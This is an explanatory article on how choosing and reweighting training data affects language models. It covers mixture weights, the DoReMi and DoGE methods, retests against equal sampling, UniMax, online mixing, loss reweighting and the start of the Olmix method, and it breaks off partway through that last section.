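# Choosing and reweighting training data: how reliably it steers what a language model learns and does

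## How training data is chosen and weighted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this by training on enormous amounts of text, including web pages, scientific papers, program code, encyclopedias and, later on, examples of the conversations it should have. This text shapes what the model learns, which tasks it does well and, to some extent, how it behaves. Developers therefore discard some texts, repeat others, and decide how much of the training each kind of text should fill. Researchers usually call choosing individual texts *data selection* and setting the shares *data mixing*. Developers have to test whether these choices produce the model they intended, and the results vary a good deal.

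### How a text changes a model

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares these guesses with the token that really follows. The *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

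loss = −log p(next token)

If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. The average loss over all positions measures how badly the model predicts a text. Different models split text into tokens differently, so to compare them researchers often divide the total loss, converted to bits, by the length of the text in bytes. This gives *bits per byte*, where lower is better.

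Training lowers the loss in small steps. Write θ for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, and ℓ(θ) for the loss on a small batch of text. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. A *gradient step* moves all of them the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training can overshoot if the rate is too large and is very slow if it is too small.

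A training text affects a model only through steps like this one, so a text that never appears in a batch has no effect. A text that appears five times changes the parameters five times, though usually by less each time, because the model already predicts it better. All texts change the same parameters, so a step on a page of Python also shifts, very slightly, what the model predicts about recipes and court rulings. This is why a choice of data can improve or damage a skill that none of the chosen texts mention.

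### The stages of training

Most of the steps happen in *pretraining*, the long first stage on general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of a full training sequence, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. *Midtraining* used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many, from a pool rich in mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents. The last stage, *post-training*, turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

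The names of the training stages are not settled. Jurafsky and Martin list pretraining, instruction tuning and preference alignment, and do not include midtraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, defines midtraining as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Its midtraining is long, at 600 billion tokens, and the data mix changes along the way, with the share of records of multi-step tool use growing from 1.5% to 3.3%. *Fine-tuning* is a looser term for any further training of a trained model on new data.

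### Mixture weights

A *domain* is any group of training texts that developers treat as a unit. They can group texts by source, such as code repositories or Wikipedia, or by topic. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) write a mixture over m domains as a vector of probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_m) that sum to one. A training run of R tokens then takes p_i·R tokens from domain i.

Suppose a developer holds 1,000 billion tokens: 900 billion of web pages, 80 billion of code and 20 billion of encyclopedia articles. The budget allows a run of R = 300 billion. Here is what three different mixtures would do with it, in billions of tokens:

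| Mixture (web, code, encyclopedia) | Web | Code | Encyclopedia | Passes over the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 270 | 24 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Flattened (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) | 207 | 62 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The *natural mixture* weights each domain in proportion to the amount of text it contains. *Stratified sampling*, the last row, draws equally from every domain. The middle row uses temperature sampling, which raises each natural weight to the power 1/T and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With T = 1 the weights stay the same, and as T grows they approach equality. The table uses T = 2, which takes the square root of each weight before rescaling. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), lists multilingual models that used values of T from 1.43 to 3.33. These values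 give languages with little text more weight than their natural share.

The weights sum to one, so within a fixed budget, adding code means cutting another kind of text. Small domains also run out, and their text is then repeated. Training on the equal mixture takes five passes through the encyclopedia. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text did almost no harm and further passes helped less and less. They therefore limit repetition when they search for a mixture.

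Giving a kind of text a larger share of the training data than it would naturally have is called *upsampling*. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues upsampled code heavily, from about 1.5% of the pool they had collected to 6.9% of the training data, which works out to roughly three passes over the code. They reduced the share of web pages modestly, from 87% to 76%.

Developers want the p that gives the trained model the lowest loss on some test material. Checking a single candidate p requires a full training run, so developers rely heavily on *proxy models*, small models that take little compute to train, in the hope that data which suits a small model will also suit a large one.

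### Domains, documents and tokens

Domain weights are imprecise because they treat every document in a domain alike. An excellent explanation of photosynthesis and a page of advertising copy about houseplants may both count as "web". Developers can use finer domains, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they divided their web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. At some point, though, it makes more sense to judge each document individually.

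The second lever is the choice of individual documents or, in fine-tuning, individual examples. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) divides such methods into two parts. A *utility function* assigns each text a score, such as the probability that it comes from Wikipedia. A *selection mechanism* uses the scores to decide whether to drop each text, keep it, or keep and repeat it. In the simplest case, *filtering*, texts or parts of texts that score below a threshold are removed before training. Because web collections run to billions of documents, the utility function must take little compute. It is often a small classifier that imitates the judgments of a slower, better evaluator.

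Developers can exert finer control by weighting individual tokens. The loss on a text is a sum over token positions, which need not count equally. With a weight w_t on each token, the sum becomes Σ w_t · (−log p_t). If a token's weight is zero, the model still reads it as context for later tokens but is not trained to predict it. Developers can combine all three methods, for example by raising the share of code, keeping only the better half of it, and ignoring the loss on licence notices.

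### What guides the choice, and towards what

To choose or weight training data, developers need some signal of which text is worth more. The oldest is human judgement, as when a team decides that an encyclopedia deserves extra weight. Another is the score from a classifier trained to tell a reference collection from raw web text. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) describes the classifier filter behind GPT-3 and PaLM, early large models from OpenAI and Google, which kept mostly high-scoring pages and a few others at random. Similarity methods turn texts into lists of numbers and keep those that lie close to examples of a target. Loss can also guide the choice, and the DoReMi method gives more weight to domains where a small model has higher loss than a reference model. Developers can also use gradients to estimate whether a training step on one text would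 lower the loss on another, which is how the LESS method picks fine-tuning examples.

Each of these signals measures quality relative to some purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, opens with the sentence "Every data selection method inherently has a target." It argues that ranking a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article requires a purpose for which one of them is better, and that this purpose affects the ranking even if nobody states it. The paper's example is the classifier used to filter DCLM, a widely used web dataset. The classifier's "good" examples were answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, together with a set of instruction data. The developers chose that pair by trying out candidates and seeing which did best on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks were the filter's target, even though it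 looks like a general measure of quality.

The same holds for older filters that favor text resembling Wikipedia and books, which is one reason Jurafsky and Martin call quality subjective. Even random selection has a target in a weak sense, because it reproduces the makeup of the pool, and the pool is whatever the web crawlers happened to collect.

Methods that state their target usually do so with a *validation set*, the examples or tasks whose results guide the choice of data. The results depend on how well that set represents what the developers want. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list biased validation sets among the main reasons a data mixture that works in one setting fails in another.

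### Random choice as a baseline

A method that selects data will nearly always produce a model that works. To find out whether the selection helped, researchers need a *baseline*, a run that differs only in lacking the selection or weighting method. For single documents or examples, the obvious baseline is a random sample of the same size. For mixtures, it is the natural mixture or stratified sampling. In their survey, Chen and colleagues still rate both as strong baselines, even though learned mixtures often beat them.

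Random selection is a surprisingly strong baseline. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five scores that rank training examples by difficulty, on the theory that models learn more from hard examples. They fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on between 1% and 75% of three question-answering datasets. Random subsets were consistently competitive with the difficult ones and often did best.

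Pandia and colleagues' explanation is that the hardest examples tend to come from a few parts of a dataset, so a model trained only on those never sees the rest. To test this, they sorted the examples into clusters and measured how far each subset's distribution over the clusters departed from that of the full set. Subsets that departed further produced lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of that may reflect size, since a tiny subset covers less and also trains a worse model. Their follow-up test is more persuasive. A selector they built for coverage alone roughly matched random choice on the three narrow datasets, where a random draw already covers everything. On Tülu 3, a far more varied collection, it beat all the other methods when the subsets were small.

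*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training on selected examples with training on a random sample of the same size and on the full set. The researchers scored 62,562 worked examples of reasoning for how well structured they were, and trained a model on the top quarter (15,607). It averaged 69.5 on their tests. Training on all the examples also gave 69.5, and training on 15,607 drawn at random gave 69.0. The gap between selected and random examples was well within the noise, whereas the researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points.

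Matching the results of training on all the data is weak evidence that a selection method chooses well, and beating them can be weak evidence too. In *LAMDAS* (2025), a random subset of a large code collection beat the whole collection in continued pretraining. The researchers attribute this to the longer run making the model forget more of its ordinary language ability. If a selection method had been compared only with the full dataset, a gain from stopping earlier would have been credited to the method. The selection methods in that study did also beat the random subset. To keep differences in size from affecting its comparison, *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) excludes rule-based filters, which cannot guarantee subsets of equal size.

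### Four questions

A reported gain from choosing data can mean several things, then, and four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the measure that guided the choice of data move?
2. Did the method beat a simple baseline, with the same amount of training?
3. What happened to abilities and behaviours that nobody measured while choosing?
4. Did the effect survive in larger models, and through later training?

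Even the simplest of these questions, whether the measure moved, is hard to answer with small models. They do no better than chance on many tests, and noise hides the differences between them. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this partly by scoring small models on bits per byte, which improves smoothly long before a model starts to get answers right. They also dropped some tests, including a set of yes-or-no questions on which models mostly switched between favouring the more common answer and favouring the less common one. To test a new midtraining source, they trained on 5 billion tokens of the source plus 5 billion of web text and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, which is a stricter baseline than no extra training.

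An *off-target effect* is a change in something the validation set does not cover. For example, Jurafsky and Martin cite findings that models trained on text with toxic passages filtered out produce somewhat less toxic language but are also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a moderation tool. Off-target effects can also involve style. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), long reasoning traces came to dominate the longest texts in the training mix for Mellum2, a model whose uses include completing code in editors. The traces pulled the model towards reasoning-style output in general, so the developers cut them back. One partial safeguard is to hold back some tests while choosing data, as Ettinger and colleagues did with four benchmarks. Each benchmark matched a broad ability they were already trying to improve, so the set guards against overfitting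 to particular tests but would not catch damage to other abilities.

The evidence is mixed on whether small proxy models can predict how data mixtures will rank for larger models. In the *Olmix* study, Chen and colleagues trained proxy models and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. Rankings from proxies with at least 15 million parameters were close to those from the large models, with correlations above 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.73 for proxies with one million parameters, a size that an earlier method had recommended.

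In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the rankings much more fragile. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM came out ahead at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They explain that, to a first approximation, a gradient step on a training text lowers the validation loss to the extent that the training and validation gradients point the same way. A further term, which depends on how sharply the loss curves, grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking. They therefore propose training proxies at a very low learning rate, where that term hardly matters. Over 23 versions of the data, this raised the rank correlation with separately tuned one-billion-parameter models above 0.95.

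The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues varied only the shares of topics. Wang and colleagues also varied filtering and the removal of duplicates, and they tuned the large models separately for each dataset, as a real development team would. Neither study tested models with more than a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Gains from a data mix can also fail to carry over from one model of practical size to another. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that the Mellum2 developers tried Olmo 3's mix of long documents but could not reproduce the improvement that Olmo 3's developers had found. The original result could still be correct, since the two models had previously been trained on different text.

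The effect of later training is easier to check, because a developer can run a short version of it. During midtraining experiments, Ettinger and colleagues gave the models trained on candidate data mixes a quick round of instruction tuning and tested them again as assistants. The improvements from the midtraining data remained.

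## DoReMi: weighting domains by where a small model lags

DoReMi sets mixture weights automatically, without using benchmarks. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues train two small models, measure where one lags behind the other, and use the gaps to weight the domains for a much larger model. Before that, developers mostly set the weights by intuition or tuned them on benchmarks, which can take thousands of training runs. Several groups have since retested DoReMi, and their results range from a modest gain to a large loss.

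### The procedure

A high loss on a domain can mean two things. The model may need more practice, or the text may simply be hard to predict, as a list of serial numbers is, and then extra training is wasted. To tell these apart, DoReMi uses a *reference model* that has already finished training. The *excess loss* on a text is the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss. It is large only where the reference model predicts the text well and the current model does not yet. The procedure has four steps:

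1. Train a small reference model on some starting mixture, such as equal weights or the dataset's default weights.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, from scratch. At every step, compute its excess loss on each domain and raise the weights of the domains where it is highest.
3. Average the weights over the whole of the proxy's training.
4. Discard both small models and train the large model on data sampled with the averaged weights.

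Step 2 approximately solves a minimax problem. Write L_i(θ) for the proxy's average loss on domain i, L_i(ref) for the reference model's, and p_i for the weight of the domain:

min over θ, max over p, of Σ p_i · [L_i(θ) − L_i(ref)]

The maximum over p puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the proxy can lower the total only by improving its worst domain. In practice the weights move gradually, by a multiplicative update:

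new p_i = p_i · exp(ηλ_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(ηλ_j)

Here λ_i is the excess loss on domain i in the current batch, with negative gaps on single tokens set to zero, and η is the step size. Suppose two domains start at 0.5 each, with excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, and the step size is 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.4, or 0.746, and the second 0.5 × e^0.1, or 0.553. Dividing both by their sum gives about 0.57 and 0.43. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the first domain would hold 95% of the weight. Normally the first domain's excess loss would shrink, because the higher weight makes the proxy learn that domain faster.

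Xie and colleagues used a step size of 1 and did little tuning. After each update they mixed in a tiny equal share for every domain, so that no weight could reach zero. They also checked that both parts of the excess loss matter. With 280-million-parameter models, the default weights gave an average loss of 2.32 and DoReMi gave 2.13. Favouring the domains where the proxy had the highest raw loss gave 2.62, and favouring those where the reference model had the lowest loss gave 4.18.

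### The original result

The main experiment used the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection with 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters, and the final model had 8 billion. The final model averaged 26.56% accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks when trained with the DoReMi weights, against 20.03% with the Pile's default weights. With the DoReMi weights, it matched the default-weight model's final accuracy after 75,000 of 200,000 steps, about 2.6 times faster. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute needed for the large one.

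DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from the Pile-CC domain from 11% of the mixture to 61%, and that of YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5%. It cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%.

The 6.5-point gain is less impressive because it depended heavily on the size of the proxy. With proxies of 70 million, 150 million and one billion parameters, the same 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.1, 2.5 and 2.3 points. The one-billion proxy also produced a different mixture, with 12% Pile-CC and 33% OpenWebText2, another web collection. Xie and colleagues suspect that their optimiser works less well on larger proxies.

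DoReMi's gains on the Pile may have come mostly from correcting poor default weights, which were an educated guess. On GLaM, a Google dataset with eight domains, the baseline was equal weights, and a first round of DoReMi about matched its accuracy. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's weights, did as well as weights that Google had tuned on benchmarks. That result is still useful because DoReMi had no access to the benchmarks.

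### How a domain can improve on less data

The original paper's most surprising claim is that the loss fell on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share of the training data. On arXiv papers it fell from 1.64 to 1.38, even though their weight was cut to about a thirtieth of what it had been.

Xie and colleagues explain this with a toy example. Take three domains that use only three tokens. The first always produces the same token, the second produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third picks among them at random. A simple model starts by guessing that all tokens are equally likely. After n samples from a domain, its expected squared error there is

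(nH + Δ) / (n + 1)²

where H measures how unpredictable the domain is and Δ how far the starting guess is from the truth. In the random domain the starting guess is already right, so Δ is zero and samples can only add noise. In the constant domain H is zero and the error shrinks very fast. The developer can therefore take every sample away from the random domain, give them to the other two, and lose nothing. On this example DoReMi chose weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0.

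With real data, training on one domain can also improve a model's predictions in another, which the toy example leaves out. More training on varied web text can improve a model's grammar and general knowledge, which helps it predict the text of scientific papers.

Still, the evidence that every domain improved looks odd. The 8-billion-parameter baseline has losses between 1.58 and 1.71 on all 22 domains, and its losses on program code and novels are almost the same. Code is normally much easier to predict than novels. In a later study, described below, a model has a loss of about 1.4 on GitHub code and 3.8 on books. The reason for the similarity is unclear. Xie and colleagues packed texts from different domains into the same sequences, and if the measurement blurred the domains together, a general improvement would look like an improvement in each. When they made the final model the same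 size as the proxy, between 15 and 22 of the domains improved. Retests elsewhere that report results for each domain found improvement in at most four of seven.

### DoGE: aiming at chosen domains

DoReMi's target is implicit: it tries to bring every domain close to the level of the reference model. It offers no way to ask for a model that is good at Catalan or at reading legal contracts. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, replaced the excess loss with a gradient score that does have an explicit target. For domain j, the score is large when the domain's gradient points the same way as the target's:

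W_j = ∇L_j · ∇L_target

DoGE trains a single proxy model and multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential of W_j at every step. As in DoReMi, the averaged weights are then used to train a larger model. The target can be the average of all training domains or a domain that is not in the training data.

Fan and colleagues tested the second option on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection with seven domains. They removed each domain in turn from the training data, kept a small sample of it to guide the weights, and trained models of 124 million parameters on the other six. They report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

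DoGE beat equal weights on all seven domains left out of training. With GitHub as the target, it moved weight to Stack Exchange, a site where programmers answer questions, and perplexity on GitHub fell from 6.68 to 5.09. With the web collection C4 as the target, it moved weight to CommonCrawl, also web text. Without training on C4, the resulting model predicted it better than a model trained on equal parts of C4 and the other six domains (perplexity 64.0 against 70.7). These models are tiny, but the weights make sense and the effect is large, so this is good evidence that reweighting can steer a model towards a chosen kind of text.

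The gains were smaller when averaged over all domains. A 684-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.81 with DoGE and 16.53 with equal weights. With DoReMi, it had a perplexity of 17.17, worse than equal weights, when the small models trained for 10,000 steps, and 16.12 when they trained for 50,000. DoReMi's weights swung up and down throughout, and the two runs ended with quite different average weights. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) suggests this is because large training runs usually see each text only once, so the loss on a domain in any one batch is noisy, and DoReMi's updates follow the noise.

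### Retests against equal sampling

The most influential re-examination is *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains and compared existing mixing methods with stratified sampling, which weights domains equally. No method beat stratified sampling on all six combinations. DoReMi beat it on three, but on a mixture of CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, DoReMi's perplexity was 6.9 points higher, the largest shortfall of any method. DoGE beat stratified sampling on only one combination.

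To find out why, Chen and colleagues rewrote the methods in a common form. Each method that adjusts weights during a run implicitly assumes a *mixing law*, a rule for how the next stretch of training will change the losses:

next loss on domain i = current loss on domain i − b · Σ_j A_ij · p_j

A_ij measures how much training on domain j helps domain i, and b is a scaling factor. Suppose that training on Stack Exchange lowers the loss on Stack Exchange by 0.03 and on GitHub by 0.01. A good method should raise Stack Exchange's weight based on both effects, 0.04 in total. DoReMi's version of A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, so it counts only the 0.03 reduction on Stack Exchange itself. DoGE fills in the whole table using products of gradients.

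Chen and colleagues then measured the true effects by training on many mixtures. The linear form of the law was quite accurate, as was a related form used by methods that fit a regression to finished runs. The inaccuracies were in the numbers that the methods put into the table. Methods whose numbers were closer to the measured ones tended to beat stratified sampling by more, though the relationship was only moderately strong.

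Their own method, also called Aioli, estimates the table directly. It spends part of each training round on one domain at a time, in shuffled order, and records how every domain's loss changes. Aioli beat stratified sampling on all six combinations, by 0.27 perplexity points on average. With baseline perplexities between 16 and 47, that is around a 1% improvement. The consistency is more impressive than the size, which shows how little there was to gain over equal weights in these experiments.

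*TANDEM* (2026), a paper on another mixing method, offers a simple explanation for why equal weights are so hard to beat. Most of these studies measure a model's performance by its unweighted average loss across domains. Training on an equal mixture minimises almost exactly that quantity, as long as there is enough fresh text. Reweighting helps more when some domains are small, because equal sampling then repeats their text until the model memorises it.

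The experiments in *TANDEM* fit this account. With plenty of text, its method barely beat equal weights, with a perplexity of 25.43 against 25.74 for a 160-million-parameter model. The gap was larger with a sample of only 300 million tokens, where the perplexities were 28.07 and 31.53. DoReMi did badly on the small sample, and it got worse as the models grew. At one billion parameters its perplexity was 56.53, against 29.91 for equal weights. One possible reason is that a reference model that has memorised repeated text is a poor guide to what the proxy can still learn. DoReMi's perplexity of 28.32 with plenty of text is not independent evidence, because that experiment reused the weights that Chen and colleagues had found for *Aioli*.

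At least one recent study did find a gain from DoReMi. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, trained models of up to 300 million parameters on SlimPajama. DoReMi and DoGE both averaged 36.5% accuracy on nine benchmarks, against 35.4% for equal weights. Their own method, which groups texts by the similarity of their gradients rather than by source label, averaged 37.9%. A one-point difference is small at this level of accuracy, and on some of the benchmarks all the models scored close to chance.

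### UniMax: a rule with no learning

All of these retests used small models, and most measured perplexity. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, using models from 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters and tests of coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answers. The training text came from Dolma, a public collection of 2.1 trillion tokens.

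The winner was UniMax, a rule first designed for multilingual models. It spreads training as evenly as possible over the domains but limits how many times any text may repeat. The developer from the previous section has 300 billion training tokens to divide among web pages, code and an encyclopedia. With a limit of one pass, the encyclopedia supplies all 20 billion of its tokens, code supplies all 80 billion of its own, and web pages fill the remaining 200 billion. With a limit of two passes, the encyclopedia supplies 40 billion and the other two supply 130 billion each. The rule needs no proxy model and takes almost no compute.

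Held and colleagues compared nine mixtures under two conditions. In one, text was plentiful. In the other, they shrank every domain so that a short run would repeat it as often as a run of 1.6 trillion tokens would repeat the full collection. These are the average ranks at the largest scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst:

| Mixture | Plentiful text | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| UniMax | 1.2 | 2.0 |
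| Equal weights | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Natural mixture | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Hand-set weights from an earlier OLMo model | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| DoReMi, three reference mixtures | 6.2 to 9.0 | 5.0 to 9.0 |
| Online data mixing, two versions | 2.4 and 4.2 | 4.4 and 5.8 |

Equal weights worked well when text was plentiful but poorly once it had to be repeated, and the natural mixture did the reverse. UniMax behaves like equal weighting when text is plentiful and moves towards the natural mixture as domains run out, which probably explains most of its success. The tests used benchmark questions, so the result also does not depend on a perplexity measure that favours equal weights.

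Held and colleagues then added estimates of usefulness to the rule. Their method, UtiliMax, borrows from the mathematics of investment portfolios. It maximises the estimated usefulness of the mixture, minus a penalty for concentrating on a few domains. The estimates come either from small training runs on each dataset or from a language model that reads samples and judges whether they would help with the benchmarks. Using the language model takes about 200 times less compute, and it gave the best average rank among five mixtures, 1.6, compared with 4.8 for DoReMi. But unlike UniMax, this version uses the benchmarks' development questions to choose data, so good scores on those benchmarks are weaker evidence of other abilities.

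### What held up

The following table collects the direct comparisons between DoReMi and equal weights. Higher accuracy is better, and lower perplexity is better.

| Study and setting | Largest model | Equal weights | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, short proxy training | 684M | perplexity 16.53 | 17.17 |
| Fan and colleagues, long proxy training | 684M | perplexity 16.53 | 16.12 |
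| Chen and colleagues (*Aioli*), all seven domains | 160M | perplexity 26.43 | 27.13 |
| *TANDEM*, scarce text | 1B | perplexity 29.91 | 56.53 |
| Xu and colleagues | 300M | accuracy 35.4% | 36.5% |

DoReMi's large gain over the Pile's default weights has not been replicated. None of these retests used the Pile or a model as large as 8 billion parameters, and Held and colleagues note that an exact comparison is no longer possible because parts of the dataset have been removed over copyright problems. The claim that DoReMi is a generally better way to choose a mixture has not held up. Whether it beats equal weights depends on how long the small models train, which domains are in the pool and how often text repeats, and a developer cannot easily predict the result for a given project.

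There is better evidence for the broader idea that weights change what a model learns, sometimes greatly. Small models can also find useful weights, as the experiments with missing domains showed. The gains are largest where the target differs from an equal average of the domains or where some domains are scarce. In other cases, a developer loses little by using UniMax.

### Changing the mixture during training

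DoReMi and DoGE adjust the weights while the proxy trains, but the large model then trains on one fixed mixture. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call this static mixing, as opposed to dynamic or online mixing, where the weights change during the main run. Online mixing is appealing because a model may need different text early and late in training, and because measuring the model itself avoids having to guess how a proxy's results will scale up.

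Early results from changing the weights during training were discouraging. When Fan and colleagues split the DoGE weights into two or three stages and applied them in order, average perplexity did not clearly improve, and with ten stages it became much worse. The comparison by Held and colleagues included two versions of an online method that treats domains like slot machines with unknown payouts. In the version described in the method's paper, the response to payouts fades over time and the weights drift towards equality, while in the released code the response does not fade. The fading version did better when text was plentiful, with an average rank of 2.4 against 4.2, which suggests that drifting towards equal weights helped more than reacting to the payouts.

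Online adjustment looks more useful for correcting poorly chosen initial weights. Chen and colleagues had five mixing methods, including DoReMi and DoGE, choose weights from shortened runs, as a developer on a budget would. They then compared keeping those weights for the full run with letting Aioli adjust them during training. Aioli lowered perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average and 12 at most.

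Newer methods try to make the measurements more accurate. *RegMix-D* (2026) predicts a changing mixture from the full loss curves of many proxy runs. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) introduces OP-Mix, which needs no separate proxies. It pauses training and fits a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each domain. Averaging the adapters in different proportions approximates training on different mixtures, so the method can test many candidates without training on each one. It then fits a curve to the results and continues the main run on the best mixture.

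Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 150, 300 and 530 million parameters on five domains, using the natural mixture for the first fifth of each run. OP-Mix lowered average perplexity by 6.3% compared with keeping the natural mixture throughout. It was also 5% to 6% better than Chen and colleagues' *Olmix*, which fits a regression to separate proxy runs. The 6.3% is hard to compare with Aioli's gain because the natural mixture is a weaker baseline here than stratified sampling would have been. Hu and colleagues averaged perplexity equally over the domains, while the natural mixture trains mostly on the largest ones.

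OP-Mix may be more useful later in training, when new datasets arrive one after another. In that setting it nearly matched retraining on all the data together, with up to 66% less compute.

### Reweighting the loss instead of the text

Giving mathematics a larger share of the mixture shows the model more mathematical text and also makes mathematics count for more in every gradient step. A developer can separate these effects by keeping the texts the same and multiplying the loss on each domain by a factor. DoReMi trains its proxy this way, with equal amounts of every domain in each batch and the weights scaling the losses. It then uses the same weights as sampling shares to train the large model. Xie and colleagues found that the two methods are not interchangeable. At one billion parameters, the proxy had an average loss of 2.02, while a model of the same size that used the weights for sampling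 had 1.83.

In that experiment, sampling was the better choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, found a large benefit from scaling the losses, in a different setting. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts web text to one part mathematics, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

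| Same texts, different treatment | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web text first, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Mathematics first, then web text | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Mixed throughout, equal loss factors | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Mixed throughout, mathematics loss doubled | 32.3% | 38.6% |

Doubling the factor for mathematics improved both scores. Li and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. All domains share one rate, and the best rate for web text may not be the best for mathematics. Giving each domain its own factor acts roughly like giving it its own learning rate, without reducing the amount of web text.

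Finding the right factor by trial and error would take many runs, so Li and colleagues propose a rule, LARE, that sets it during training. LARE makes each domain's factor inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss, then rescales the factors to average one. In the experiment above, LARE ended with a factor for mathematics 2.4 times that for web text, because the loss on web text was almost six times as high. Unlike DoReMi, which raises the weight of domains where the model lags behind a reference, LARE uses no reference and gives larger factors to domains that already have a low loss, on the theory that their gradients are less noisy.

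The largest test used 240 billion tokens and added code to the mixture. Compared with training on the same texts with equal loss factors, LARE raised the average over five benchmarks by 7.84 points. GSM8K rose from 29.7% to 46.8%, but MMLU only from 34.1% to 35.0%, so nearly all of the gain was in mathematics and code. Those two domains made up only an eighth of the mixture and consisted of questions with answers, much like the benchmarks. A mixture with more mathematics is therefore an important comparison. In the 30-billion-token experiments, an even split between web text and mathematics still gave the highest mathematics score, though it somewhat reduced general knowledge.

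Each of these figures comes from a single run, though the improvement appeared with several mixtures and training lengths. Li and colleagues warn that changing the loss factors may also affect how strongly a model picks up biases and harmful content from its training data, but they did not measure this.

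## Olmo 3: finding a data mixture with many small models

DoReMi learns its weights while it trains a single proxy model. The developers of Olmo 3 instead trained many small models, each on a different mixture, tested them all, and used the scores to predict which mixture would work best for the large models. Several earlier methods worked the same way, but their design choices conflicted and often came with no stated reason. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues tested those choices one at a time and built their own method, also called Olmix, from the options that worked best.

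### The three steps

1. Train a set of small proxy models, each on a different fixed mixture, and score every one of them on the same test tasks.
2. For each task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the mixture weights.
3. Use the formulas to find the weights with the best predicted average.

Most of the experiments used web text from 24 topics. Each proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, with a mixture drawn at random from around the natural one. The score was bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and question answering. To check the predictions, Chen and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the chosen mixtures. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one proxy takes about a thousandth as much compute as one of these larger models.

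### From weights to scores

The formula for task i is

f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i·p)

Here p is the list of mixture weights, and A_i·p is short for A_i1·p_1 + … + A_im·p_m, a sum over all m domains. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove. A lower A_ij means that text from domain j helps more with task i.

The form comes from *Data Mixing Laws*, in which Ye and colleagues predicted the loss on each training domain. Their version also multiplies the exponential by a factor k_i. Chen and colleagues dropped this factor because adding log k_i to every entry of A_i has the same effect, since the weights sum to one.

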